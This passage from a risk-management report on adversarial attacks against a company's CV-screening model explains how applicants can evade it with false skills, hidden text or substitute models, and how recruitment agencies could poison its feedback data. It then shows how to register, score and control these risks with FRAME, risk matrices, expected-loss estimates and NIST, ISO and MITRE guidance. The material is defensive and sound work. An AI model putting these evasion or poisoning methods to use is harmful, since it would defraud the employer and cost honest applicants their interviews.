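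A search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, found no gradient-based attacks. The phishing detector mentioned earlier had trouble classifying mostly pages that were unlike anything in its training data, and the attackers' tricks were decades old.

A model in use is also harder to reach than a model in a laboratory. Facebook's spam detector, another of their cases, combined machine learning with other techniques in four layers. The top layers blocked attacks at scale, including attempts to learn about the system by sending it many queries, so few events reached the deep-learning models at the bottom. Spammers didn't get an immediate response and might not have known that the detector used a model.

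Their third case was a 2021 contest in which teams altered phishing pages to evade a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on what they already knew about phishing. A criminal who cares more about time than queries might well prefer the third-placed team's method.

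Research papers give a risk manager little help with such questions. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning among the 1,549 that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. Only three of the 88 gave any cost in money, and none accounted for human effort. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, which draws on a survey of 271 practitioners, reports that all six of the most studied kinds of attack could apply to systems in use, but that researchers often assume attackers have information they would rarely get.

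Raff, Benaroch and Farris make a similar argument from the company's side in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025). They treat risk as the probability of an attack multiplied by its cost, and conclude that attacks are improbable in most business settings. For example, a thief gains little from extracting a model trained only on public data, and customers can't easily evade a model that only staff use. The main exceptions are cases where an attack costs far more than an ordinary mistake. A bank that wrongly approves a loan can often recover the money through the courts, but if the borrower is an attacker, the money may have gone abroad the same day. They advise most companies not to pay for models built to resist attack, since other safeguards are often cheaper.

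Basic security may also deserve the money first. Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, drew on test attacks against machine-learning systems at Microsoft and reported that access control and permissions remained the most important safeguard. As IBM's figures showed, organisations with an AI-related breach seldom had proper access controls. If anyone in the company can edit the hiring records, an attacker does not need a sophisticated poisoning technique.

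### The case against

Most of this evidence concerns gradient-based attacks. The candidate with two false skills didn't compute a gradient, and neither did the people who altered Facebook posts or hijacked the remoteli.io bot. Prompt injection needs only a sentence in plain English. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls gradient-based attacks impractical against network intrusion detection systems, because outsiders can't see the model's gradients or freely query it. The more practical attacks are simple changes that an attacker can make without any knowledge of the model.

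Apruzzese and colleagues want companies and researchers to weigh attacks by their real cost. They see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, since those are the common kind, but they don't claim that models are safe. They also admit that they can't prove their title, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", because an attacker who did compute them might leave no sign of it.

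The thin record of incidents is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If a company detects one attack in twenty and suffers ten in a year, the chance that it detects none of them is 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 60%. A company that suffers no attacks is certain to detect none. A year with no detected attacks is therefore only about 1.7 times as likely for the safe company as for the one with ten attacks, and it should raise a manager's confidence that the company is safe only a little.

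The cost argument may also weaken with time. If attackers prefer crude methods because expert work is expensive, anything that makes that work cheaper will change their choice. Megas and colleagues warn that AI could help unskilled attackers and make attacks faster and easier to repeat. Musser and colleagues had already expected attacks on AI systems to become more common, and argued that the many unfixed flaws in ordinary software were no reason to wait.

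On balance, the sceptics are right about sophisticated attacks and about what to do first. The employer shouldn't spend much on the possibility that an applicant will train a substitute model to perfect his CV. But it has no good reason to ignore false skills, hidden text and corrupted hiring records, which are easy to try and obviously benefit someone. A single entry for "adversarial attacks" in the risk register, rated unlikely, doesn't separate these simple attacks from the sophisticated ones.

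### How far existing processes stretch

If some of these attacks belong in the programme, the company has to decide whether to adapt its existing processes or set up new ones. Musser and colleagues gave an early answer from a workshop, where participants agreed that the CVE list, severity scores and private reporting of flaws to suppliers were "likely broad enough" for many AI vulnerabilities. Participants thought the differences between AI and conventional software vulnerabilities might complicate matters but didn't justify a separate set of processes. This was expert judgement rather than the result of a trial, and Musser and colleagues recommended that organisations experiment.

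Some parts of the existing process probably apply more easily to models than others. A researcher can report a weakness in the CV model to its vendor, just as she reported the PDF flaw. A public vulnerability number is less useful if the weakness exists only in a version one employer has retrained on its own records.

NIST held a workshop on the draft Cyber AI Profile in January 2026, three and a half years after the one that Musser and colleagues describe. Participants supported the profile, but several basics were still missing. According to NIST, companies were trying out governance committees and chief AI officers, and who should be accountable for AI security remained an open question. Participants had trouble testing AI systems and discussed performance metrics, benchmarks and certification that might help. They also raised the lack of visibility into how suppliers train their systems.

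Workshop participants wanted examples and practical resources, especially for smaller organisations, but they also asked NIST to avoid guidance so specific that it would soon be out of date. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026), the official account, lists the need for a consistent AI taxonomy among the main themes. Researchers don't use terms consistently either. Apruzzese and colleagues quote one paper in which a "white-box" attacker knows the training data and another in which the attacker doesn't. A company that buys a "white-box test" should therefore ask what the tester will know.

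### What a company can change by itself

Divided ownership is the easiest cause to remove, because the employer can act without anyone's permission and without waiting for NIST to settle the general question of accountability. It can name one owner for the CV model's security and have the data scientists, security team and compliance staff agree on a description of each attack and who it would hurt.

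Before renewing a contract, an organisation can also ask which attacks the vendor has tested and what the results were, rather than rely on assumptions. A small customer may not get a full answer, though even a refusal is useful information. A common form of certification would help.

A company can partly close the scope gaps itself by drawing up its own crosswalk and checking that every attack appears somewhere. However, it can't change the expectations of its auditors and customers, which follow the published standards. If every company makes its own crosswalk, the results will also be hard to compare. NIST and ISO would have to provide a shared one.

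The employer depends even more on others to estimate likelihood. It can sample its own CVs, but it can't find out what happened to other employers unless they tell it. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 experts to rank what the field should do, and sharing information about threats and incidents came second in importance. Several of the writers work for a company that sells security testing, so their call for more audits should be treated with caution, but they have less to gain from recommending information sharing. A trusted body would have to collect the reports and protect the companies that make them.

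Researchers will have to find the missing patch, since neither the company nor a standards body can supply it. But the company can change its rule for closing a ticket. For the PDF library, the owner had to show that the flaw was gone. For the CV model, he could instead show that a defined set of attacks succeeds no more often than the company has agreed to tolerate, get a named manager to accept the remaining risk, and set a date for the next test.

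## Recording each model and rating its adversarial risk

A company can't decide how many successful attacks it will tolerate until it knows which models it has and what an attack on each could cost. It needs a register of models, either as a separate list or as part of the asset register. It also needs a way to rate the attacks on each model, even though nobody knows how often they happen.

In the CV example, the employer is an EU company that receives 60,000 CVs a year, up from 40,000, and has 6,000 interview places. It buys the screening model from a supplier. The places go to the applicants with the highest scores, so the cut-off depends on the other applicants' scores instead of staying at 0.6. Each year the employer sends the supplier feedback on how recent recruits have done, some of it from recruitment agencies, and the supplier uses it to retrain the model.

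### What a register entry needs

An ordinary asset register might list the model as "CV screening, cloud service", with the supplier's name and the contract's renewal date. Nobody could tell from this who is able to attack the model. Breier, Baldwin and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security*, suggest questions for each stage of a model's life. They ask, for example, whether the training data came from trustworthy sources, who labelled it, how a model in use gets its input and whether its outputs stay confidential. The employer's answers, together with a few business facts, might produce this entry:

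| Field | Entry for the CV model | Reason for recording it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Ranks applicants for interview | An attacker's likely motive |
| Who can query it | Applicants, recruiters, the supplier's staff and its trial customers | Evasion, extraction and membership inference usually need queries |
| What they get back | Applicants learn only whether they have an interview; trial customers see scores | Exact scores make several attacks easier |
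| Training data and feedback | The supplier's collection of CVs; the employer's feedback, partly from agencies | Poisoning needs a way into this data, and a leak would expose it |
| Supplier and version | Supplier's name, version number, date of last retraining, any outside model it builds on | A test result applies to one version |
| What acts on the output | Scheduling software invites the top 6,000 automatically | Nobody checks a score before it takes effect |
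| People it affects | 60,000 applicants a year, and the recruiters | Some of the harm falls on people outside the company |
| Owner | A named recruitment manager | Someone has to keep the entry correct |

How the output is used can matter more than anything about the model. Here a false score leads straight to an invitation, but it would do little harm if recruiters read every CV and used the score only to decide which to read first.

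A model's version is harder to record than a PDF library's, because a supplier may retrain the model without changing its version number. The employer therefore also needs the date of the last retraining and a contract that requires the supplier to announce the next one.

The register should cover more than models. According to Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law firm's summary, the inventory in NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile covers "AI models, APIs, keys, agents, data . . . and their integrations and permissions". Farmer and Abutouq, in *Cyber AI Profiles*, add that the inventory includes AI embedded in other products, along with maps of how data flows from end to end. The employer's map would show each CV going from the upload page through the PDF library to the model and on to the scheduling software.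 It would also show feedback going from the agencies to the supplier, which is easy to forget because it happens only once a year.

These details may change before the profile is final. NIST's *Discussion Essay Working Session 3 Cyber AI Profile* (2026) reports more than 1,400 comments on the draft.

### Finding models that nobody registered

Suppose the employer believes it has only the CV model, but three more are in use. A data scientist has left a model running on a server, where it ranks staff for internal transfers. A recruiter pastes CVs into a public chatbot from her own account. The latest update to the payroll software added a fraud detector.

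NHIMG, a trade website about the accounts and keys that software uses, recommends starting with the systems that create AI assets, such as software build pipelines, model registries and the logs that record new accounts and keys. This advice is not a research finding, but it makes sense because putting a model into use almost always leaves a record in one of these systems, even if the engineer forgets to fill in a form. The security team could also search servers for saved model files, or search code for machine-learning libraries. Either search should turn up the data scientist's model.

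Neither would find the recruiter's chatbot, because she hasn't installed anything. Network logs might show her work computer connecting to it, and expense claims might show a subscription. If she uses her own phone and a free account, the company's systems will have no trace of it, and the company will have to ask her. People will answer more honestly if the company first promises not to punish anyone for their answers.

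The fraud detector is probably the hardest to find. The payroll software already exchanges data with its supplier every day, so the network logs may look the same before and after the update. The employer can read the release notes and ask the supplier which functions use learned models, whether those models train on the employer's data and whether the supplier will give notice of new ones. The supplier may not know the full answer if it buys components from other companies.

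Comparing two searches gives a rough estimate of how many models are still missing. Suppose the technical search finds 20 models and the staff survey finds 15, with 12 on both lists. The survey therefore found 60% of the technical search's models (12 of 20). If its 15 models are also 60% of all models, there are 25 in total. The two lists together contain 23, so about two are missing. The method assumes that the searches are independent, and it underestimates the total if some models, such as those inside purchased software, are hard to find in both searches.

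A model needs only a one-line entry if no outsider can influence its input or training data and neither a wrong output nor a leak would hurt anyone.

### Scores for individual attacks

Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, tried to give attacks on models a severity score similar to the one ordinary software flaws get. They asked eight experts to compare the attributes of attacks two at a time, judging, for example, whether an attacker would find it harder to obtain data similar to the training data or to gain access to sensor data, and by how much. A standard method, the analytic hierarchy process, turns these comparisons into weights and detects contradictions, such as rating A harder than B, B harder than C and C harder than A. The experts revised their answers until the answers were consistent. Agreement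 between the experts was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, which Bitton and colleagues consider strong.

The experts gave the most weight to what an attacker must have and know, and less to the damage or the success rate. The attacks they rated most severe were therefore those that require little of the attacker: evasion using only the model's decisions, evasion using a substitute model, and extraction through queries. Poisoning scored fairly low despite its impact, because the attacker must be able to write to the training data.

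That reasoning fails for the employer because its recruitment agencies can already write to the training data. A general severity score can't reflect this access, just as the PDF flaw's score of 9.8 didn't reflect how important the server was.

Bitton and colleagues also offer a way to include such local facts. They extended MulVAL, a program that works out how an attacker could combine weaknesses in a network. Each of its rules gives a set of conditions and the new ability an attacker gains if all of them hold. Suppose the PDF flaw lets an attacker run code on the employer's web server, and that server can write to the folder where the feedback data is stored. With the extension, a rule can link that folder to the model that learns from it, so the program can trace a route from a malicious PDF to a poisoned model. Without the extension, the program would treat the folder like any other.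 The drawback is that someone has to do the work of describing the systems to the program and keeping its rules up to date.

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) includes facts about the particular system in its risk score. Someone who knows the system answers 33 questions: 11 about how bad different kinds of damage would be, 18 about how easy the system is for a particular attacker to attack, and 4 about the model and its data. Each set of answers covers one attacker, so the employer would fill in the questionnaire once for an applicant and again for a trial customer of the supplier.

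The software then works through a list of attacks. For each one it multiplies the scores, between 0 and 1, of all the conditions that the attack needs. It does this separately for digital attacks and physical ones, such as placing an object in front of a camera. It takes logarithms of the results and rescales them so that the least feasible attack gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1. This is the feasibility, F. The success rate, R, comes from published experiments on the most similar systems. With I for impact, the risk score is

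S = 10 × I × [1 − (1 − F_digital × R_digital) × (1 − F_physical × R_physical)]

with a maximum of 10. Take an applicant who uses a substitute model to perfect his CV, and suppose that digital feasibility is 0.9, the success rate is 0.5, the impact is 0.8 and there is no physical route. The score is 10 × 0.8 × 0.45, or 3.6. Extra rules set the score to zero if the attack can't work at all. Applicants see only a decision, for example, so any attack that needs the model's exact scores gets zero.

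Anyone putting the method in a spreadsheet should correct the published formula for impact. It multiplies together 1 minus each damage score, so a single damage score of 0.8 gives an impact of 0.2, and the worst possible damage gives zero. But the accompanying text describes impact as rising with severity. The intended formula is presumably 1 minus that product, which gives an impact of 0.8 in the same example.

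Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six deployed systems. The one closest to CV screening was an online shop's model for scoring product reviews. The attacker in this case poses as a buyer and sees where his reviews appear. Evasion by trial and error scored 5.98 and evasion through a substitute model 5.59, while attacks that slow the system down or copy the model scored below 3. The system's operators agreed with this order and pointed out that users or administrators would soon notice a slowdown. Across all six systems, three specialists in adversarial machine learning rated the rankings' accuracy 9 out of 10 on average.

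The evaluation is weaker than that mark suggests. The specialists judged the finished rankings as a group, so they may have found them plausible without being able to reach the same results independently. The system owners judged rankings based on their own answers. Nobody compared the scores with actual attacks. The success rates depend on data that a language model extracted from research papers. When the researchers checked 50 records by hand, the average accuracy score was 0.8. Of the papers, 56% are about computer vision, and these are little help to an employer whose model processes text.

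FRAME also leaves out prompt injection and the number of queries an attack needs, although the specialists recommended adding a question about queries. The rescaling gives the most feasible attack a feasibility of 1 even on a well-protected system, so the scores are better for ranking attacks on one model than for comparing models.

A more serious problem for a risk register is that FRAME doesn't estimate how many people will attempt an attack. An attack that scores 6 does no harm if nobody has a reason to try it.

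Shapira and colleagues also show how to update a score after adding a defence. They multiply the old score by the attack's success rate against the defended model, so a score of 6.0 and a success rate of 30% give 1.8. But the old score already includes the earlier success rate, so a company using this method would overestimate its defences. If the earlier rate was 60%, the defence has halved it, and the score for a purely digital attack should fall only to 3.0.

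The questions are probably more useful than the final number. They make the owner consider attacks he might otherwise miss, and the answers can go straight into the register.

### Risk matrices

Most companies will be more familiar with a risk matrix, a grid that combines ratings for likelihood and impact, usually from 1 to 5. It is quick to use. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), which criticises the method, notes that supporters recommend it especially when data is scarce.

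The ratings are ordinal, so a 4 is more than a 2 but not necessarily twice as much, and it isn't clear what multiplying two ratings means. Suppose each step on both scales stands for a tenfold increase. A risk with likelihood 1 and impact 5 then has the same expected loss as one with likelihood 3 and impact 3, but multiplying gives 5 for the first and 9 for the second. On such a scale, people should add the ratings, which gives 6 for both.

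Cox (2008) also argues in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of hazards, partly because very different risks can get the same rating. Two people can give opposite ratings to the same risk because they must put an uncertain consequence into a single category. Cox adds that the categories are a poor basis for dividing up a security budget.

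His most worrying result is that when hazards are either frequent and mild or rare and severe, a manager who follows the matrix can do worse than one who chooses at random. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain this with a matrix that has two levels, low and high, on each axis. A hazard that is low on both axes is rated a low risk, and one that is high on a single axis is rated medium. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, "high" starts at 0.5, and frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with severity 0.7 has frequency 0.05, so it is rated medium, although frequency times severity is only 0.035. A hazard with severity 0.4 has frequency 0.35 and is rated low, but the product is 0.14, four times as much.

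Vatanpour and colleagues tested this on 12 infections spread by blood transfusion, using Canadian data. The more severe infections were indeed rarer, with a correlation of −0.81. Risks in the "low risk" category differed by a factor of up to 1,000, but the matrix put none of the 12 infections in the wrong order between categories. That error appeared only when the researchers added invented hazards that followed the same general pattern. They concluded that people should keep using matrices to inform decisions, but not to drive them.

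Evasion attacks on the CV model are frequent but cause small losses, while poisoning attacks are rare but cause large ones. Cox was concerned about risk matrices in this situation, so the employer should not rely on one to decide which attack to prioritise.

### Expected annual loss

Expected annual loss is the average yearly cost of a risk over a very long period. It equals the cost of one event multiplied by the number of events in a year or, for a rare event, by the probability that it happens in a given year.

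The employer assumes that 2% of applicants, or 1,200 people, try to manipulate the model, for example with false skills or hidden text. It assumes that 15% of them get an interview they would otherwise have missed, and that each of these 180 interviews wastes 150 euros of staff time. It also assumes a 2% probability each year that someone seriously corrupts the feedback data, in which case withdrawing the model, screening CVs by hand and settling claims would cost 2 million euros. For a leak of training records, it assumes a probability of 1% and a cost of 1.5 million euros.

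| Attack | Calculation | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 60,000 × 2% × 15% × €150 | €27,000 |
| Poisoning of the feedback data | 2% × €2 million | €40,000 |
| Leakage of training records | 1% × €1.5 million | €15,000 |

These are the risks before the employer adds any new controls.

A matrix would give a different order. On a scale where likelihood 5 means many times a year and 1 means no known case in the industry, evasion gets likelihood 5 and impact 1, for a score of 5. Poisoning and leakage each get likelihood 1 and impact 4, for a score of 4. Evasion comes first and the other two are equal, although in euros poisoning comes first and is well over twice as large as leakage. The result also depends on what people mean by impact. Someone who considered the year's total instead of a single wasted interview might rate evasion's impact as 2, which would double its score to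 10.

The three losses add up to an average of 82,000 euros a year. If the two rare events are independent, neither happens in about 97% of years, and the employer loses only the 27,000 euros from evasion. In a year with a poisoning attack, it loses more than 2 million euros. The average is a fair guide only for a company that could survive such a loss.

The evasion figures are the easiest to check, because the employer can sample its own CVs. Sampling cannot confirm that the probability of poisoning is 2%, so it helps to split that estimate into parts that people can debate separately. If 20 agencies contribute feedback, each has a 1% chance of trying to corrupt it in a given year, and one attempt in ten does serious harm, the probability is about 2% a year. All three numbers are still guesses, but the breakdown shows that adding another 20 agencies would roughly double the risk.

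Other reasonable guesses at the probability of poisoning give expected losses ranging from 10,000 euros a year (at 0.5%) to 200,000 (at 10%). Poisoning costs more than evasion only if its probability is above 1.35%, because 1.35% of 2 million euros is 27,000, the expected cost of evasion. To rank the two, the employer therefore only needs to judge whether the probability is above or below 1.35%, which is easier than estimating it exactly but still hard. The threshold also depends on the evasion figures. If 4% of applicants tried to manipulate the model instead of 2%, evasion would cost 54,000 euros and the threshold would be 2.7%.

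*Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) includes three-point estimation among its techniques for such cases. An assessor gives a low, a most likely and a high value, here 0.5%, 2% and 10%. If the probability follows a triangular distribution that peaks at 2%, its mean is the average of the three values, or about 4.2%. The expected loss is then about 83,000 euros, roughly twice the figure in the table, because the range extends much further above 2% than below it. Another common formula gives the most likely value four times the weight of each of the others, which results in a mean of about 3.1% and an expected loss of about 62,000 euros.

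With the triangle, there is about a 95% chance that the true probability is above 1.35%, so poisoning would almost certainly rank above evasion. But nobody has evidence for the triangle or for the three numbers that define it. Monte Carlo simulation, another technique on Quinn and colleagues' list, also depends on inputs that lack evidence. A program picks random values from each range thousands of times and records the resulting losses. This works well for combining several uncertain numbers, but it can't make them more accurate.

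### Applicants who lose their interviews

The 27,000 euros for evasion covers only the employer's own costs. Since there are only 6,000 interview places, each applicant who gets one by manipulating the model takes it from somebody else. If those who lose out are honest, 180 honest applicants a year miss an interview, which is 3% of all places. If one interview in ten leads to a job, 18 of them miss a job. The employer will probably never find out who these applicants were.

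The harm depends on how the employer uses the scores. If it interviewed everyone above a fixed cut-off, as it did before, it would hold 180 extra interviews and nobody would lose a place. The cost in the table would still be 27,000 euros, but the effect on applicants would be very different.

It is better to count lost interviews separately from the financial loss, so that whoever accepts the risk sees both numbers. Adding them to the total would make the ranking depend on a made-up price that most people who read the total would not know about. At 1,000 euros each, the 180 lost interviews would raise evasion from 27,000 to 207,000 euros, far above the 40,000 for poisoning. At 50 euros each, evasion would come to 36,000 and stay below poisoning. Leaving the interviews out altogether would amount to pricing them at zero.

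For rare attacks, the count should show how many people would suffer if the attack happened, because a yearly average can make the harm look minor. Suppose a poisoned model would misdirect 600 interviews before anyone noticed, and the attack has a 2% chance of happening each year. The average would be 12 misdirected interviews a year, but there would typically be none in 49 years out of 50 and 600 in the other.

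### Putting the ratings in the register

Quinn and colleagues describe a risk register as a compact table, with a separate risk detail record for anything that doesn't fit, such as the full analysis, past events and who is accountable. The employer's row for poisoning could list an expected loss of 40,000 euros a year, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000, and 600 lost interviews if the attack happens. The row for evasion could list 27,000 euros and 180 lost interviews every year. The detail record would show where the 2% came from, who estimated it and when, and that the ranking changes at 1.35%.

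The register should include the range because many managers will read only the register. A manager who sees only "40,000 euros" may mistake it for a measurement and reject a safeguard that costs 50,000 a year. If she sees the range, she knows that the safeguard might be a bargain or a waste of money, and that it could be worth paying for a better estimate before deciding.

Large companies can lose information when they combine the registers for individual systems into one for the whole enterprise. Amounts in euros are easy to add up, but a count of people will disappear unless the enterprise register has a column for it. If the risks are largely independent, adding up the low ends and the high ends of their ranges gives a total range that is too wide, because the risks are unlikely all to turn out at their worst together. If the board insists on a coloured matrix, the employer can tie each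 category to a range of euros and show poisoning in every cell that its range covers.

The owner should review the ratings on a fixed date, and sooner if any fact in the model's entry changes. For example, if the supplier started showing applicants their scores, attacks that need exact scores would no longer get an automatic zero under FRAME's rules. Applicants could also see how much each change to their CVs helped, so the assumed success rate of 15% would probably be too low.

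## Choosing security controls for each kind of attack

The register shows the damage each attack on the CV model might cause, and the employer now has to decide how to respond. It already runs many controls that could help, such as logins, backups, activity logs and a process for approving changes. For each attack, the security team can check which of these would work if extended to the model, and then look for what is missing.

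Two unfinished NIST documents can help a company choose controls. The Cyber AI Profile lists outcomes to achieve, such as knowing where training data came from. The control overlays list specific controls for achieving them. Both are voluntary for a private company in the EU.

### Outcomes in the draft Cyber AI Profile

Megas and colleagues went through all 106 outcomes in the Cybersecurity Framework and noted what AI changes about each under three headings: protecting AI systems, using AI to defend a company, and resisting attackers who use AI. Attacks on models fall under the first, which they call "Secure". They gave each outcome a priority from 1 to 3 under each heading. A 3 means "foundational", so the outcome still matters but is less urgent.

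For many outcomes, such as checking the identity of users and services, the only entry under "Secure" is that standard cybersecurity practices apply. Protecting stored data has priority 1 because models depend heavily on that data, but Megas and colleagues conclude that the measures are the same as for other software, such as encryption and backups. An enterprise therefore doesn't need a special AI product to protect stored data.

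Other outcomes require more work. Companies should record weaknesses to adversarial input alongside ordinary vulnerabilities (priority 1). They should track where training data came from and how it has changed, because a change could mean someone has poisoned it (also priority 1). They should keep clean copies of the training data and of validated model versions so they can recover from an attack (priority 2). Megas and colleagues also say that a model is generally as sensitive as the data it learned from and the data it can reach in use. By that rule, the supplier should guard the CV model as carefully as the CVs.

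The draft lists matching controls from SP 800-53 next to each outcome, taken unchanged from an existing NIST crosswalk. The outcome on recording vulnerabilities has ten matching controls, including scanning and penetration testing, but the list has no instructions for scanning or testing a model.

Megas and colleagues call setting the priorities "a subjective exercise" and warn that the draft could change significantly. NIST planned to release a fuller draft for public comment during 2026 and held three more working sessions in April and May. In November, the project's web page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments", so the preliminary draft of December 2025 is still the latest version. The "SI" in the new name stands for "Super Intelligence", which an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires US agencies to write instead of "AI".

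### Specific controls in NIST's overlays

A control overlay adapts a general set of controls to one kind of system. Here the general set is NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), which covers threats including hostile attacks, human errors and natural disasters. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, people can select controls from the catalogue, modify them, add guidance and set values it leaves open, such as how often to scan.

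The project is behind schedule. NIST first aimed to publish a draft early in its 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. Instead, NIST (2026) issued an annotated outline in January and planned a full draft by the end of June. On 2 December 2026, the only newer item on the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was a change of name. Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) became Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) on 20 October.

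The new name could cause confusion because SI already stands for "system and information integrity" in the catalogue. SI-10, for example, is a control on checking input and is unrelated to super intelligence.

The outline deals with predictive AI, and one of its two use cases is very close to the employer's: a model that screens job applicants' CVs and learns from later interviews and hires. NIST first matches the attack codes in its taxonomy to controls in the catalogue. It then marks the controls that a company should already have if it follows the moderate baseline, which is the set for systems where a security failure would do serious but not catastrophic harm. Finally, NIST tailors the controls to the use case.

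The outline covers 11 controls as examples, five of which are in the moderate baseline. In the table below, the letters stand for a family of controls, such as AC for access control. A number in brackets marks an enhancement, which adds to a basic control.

| Attack | Controls in the moderate baseline | Controls outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | CM-4 | SA-11(2), SA-15(1), SA-15(8) |
| Poisoning | AC-6, CM-2, RA-5 | SA-11(2), SI-3(8) |
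| Model extraction | SI-4(2) | SC-5(3), SC-7(10) |
| Membership inference | None | SC-7(10) |

Prompt injection is missing because NIST plans separate overlays for generative AI and for agents.

AC-6, the principle of least privilege, means giving people only the access they need for their work. Most companies apply it to staff. NIST would extend it to programs, so that the software for training, running and monitoring a model would each have its own account, with access only to specific data. In the CV system, a recruitment agency could then add feedback on its own candidates but not change anyone else's feedback, and the scheduling software could read scores but not training data.

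RA-5 covers the kind of scanning that found the faulty PDF library. NIST would extend it to machine-learning frameworks, specialised libraries and model files. Scans would run when a model goes into use, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals based on risk. They could find a malicious package such as the two LiteLLM versions, but not the CV model's vulnerability to false skills.

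CM-4 requires staff to work out the effects of a change before they make it. For a model, they have to check whether its outputs will shift, in addition to the usual software checks, such as whether an update will break another program. Even minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour. For instance, if the employer switches to a new tool for extracting text from PDFs, the same CV may get a different score even though nobody has changed the model.

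The other evasion controls apply to the model's developer. SA-11(2) requires the developer to identify who might attack the model, track weaknesses in the model, data and tools, and keep this analysis up to date. SA-15(1) requires the model to meet measurable standards before use, which can include resistance to known attacks. SA-15(8) requires the developer to reuse what it has learned about threats to similar systems. Since the employer buys its model, it would have to write these requirements into the supplier's contract and ask for evidence that the supplier meets them.

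SC-7(10), the only control with a worked example for membership inference, is meant to stop normal use of a model from leaking information about the model or its training data. A good first step for the CV model's supplier would be to stop showing exact scores to trial customers.

A company shouldn't assume that it has already done everything in the table's middle column. One that follows ISO/IEC 27001 may never have compared its controls with a NIST baseline. Even a company that has implemented the moderate baseline would need to extend it to its models, which is why the outline gives AI guidance for all five baseline controls. NIST also says it may revise the assumption that these controls are already in place.

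None of the four evasion controls would stop a manipulated CV. The catalogue distinguishes between a safeguard's functionality (its strength) and its assurance (how confident people can be in it). The four controls consist of analysis, measurement and shared knowledge, so they mainly provide assurance. SI-10, input validation, would be more direct because it checks data before a system uses it. But NIST includes it only in a list of 48 further controls it is considering, without guidance or attack codes. SI-15, which filters a system's outputs, is on the same list.

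The attack codes are incomplete too. NIST's text for SI-4(2), real-time monitoring, mentions detecting evasion and poisoning, but the only code next to it is for extraction. None of the 11 controls has the code for black-box evasion (.025), the attack that best fits an applicant who learns only whether he has an interview. Anyone using the outline should therefore read each control's text as well as search for codes.

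### What ISO/IEC 27090 and SAFE-AI add

Unlike the NIST drafts, ISO/IEC 27090 is finished. The Serbian standards body (ISS) lists its publication date as 14 October 2026 in its record *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026). The standard guides organisations that develop or use AI systems on security threats specific to those systems.

ISO27001security's commentary *ISO/IEC 27090* reports that the standard covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, including evasion, poisoning, model theft, membership inference and prompt injection. The standard spends about a page on each, explaining how it works, its possible consequences and how to detect and mitigate it. An annex maps attacks to the stages of a system's life and the assets they affect. This should make the standard useful in meetings between security staff and data scientists, who could read one page together and agree on what the attack would mean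 for their model.

The commentary also criticises the standard for largely ignoring accidents and insiders, and for concentrating on attacks that concern a system's owner. The employer itself would have to bring the applicants who lose their interviews into the discussion.

MITRE's *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) is more useful for planning an audit. It identifies 100 controls in SP 800-53 that AI may affect, and divides a system into four elements: the environment (such as networks and servers), the software platform, the model and the data. For each threat, it lists the relevant controls under each element and describes the residual risk. It also includes questions for assessors to ask about the controls.

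For data poisoning, for example, they list input validation and monitoring under the data element. The residual risk is that the data a company uses to check new records may itself be incomplete or unrepresentative. If nearly all of the employer's past hires came from one agency, comparing new feedback with those hires could make honest feedback from other agencies look suspicious.

Kressel and colleagues also point out that when a supplier runs an AI service, the supplier and customer usually share responsibility for a control. Under AC-6, for instance, the CV model's supplier decides which of its staff can change the model, while the employer decides which agencies can send feedback. The contract should record this division, or each side may assume that the other is doing the work. *SAFE-AI* does not cover fairness. Its 100 controls are also a lot for a small company, which would do better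 to start with the threats it has rated highest.

### Defences inside the model

Some defences change the model itself. The best-known defence against evasion is adversarial training. Instead of minimising the average loss on past examples as they are, it minimises the average loss on the worst version of each example that an attacker could produce:

(1/n) Σ max L(f_θ(xᵢ + d), yᵢ)

where the maximum is over all changes d up to a chosen size. In practice, the training program repeatedly attacks the model, finds changes that fool it and adjusts the parameters so that those changes work less well.

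All these attacks take a lot of computing. Raff and colleagues, citing a 2018 paper, estimate that a robust model (one that is hard to fool) can easily need 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one. Techniques have improved since then, so a company should get a current estimate before ruling out a robust model on cost.

Adversarial training can also make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs, because the model has to stop using clues that are useful but easy to fake, such as the number of skills on a CV.

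Engineers also have to decide which input changes to train against, because a model that has learned to ignore swapped synonyms may still be misled by hidden text. Training won't help a model detect a false claim of a skill that looks exactly like a true one.

In December 2025, Megas and colleagues still noted limitations in each of the methods they list for making AI systems more resilient: model hardening, ensembles (several models that work together) and backups. Restoring an earlier version of a model doesn't help if it has the same weakness, and building a new one that resists the attack may be difficult. This is official guidance rather than an experimental result, so it doesn't show how vulnerable any particular model remains.

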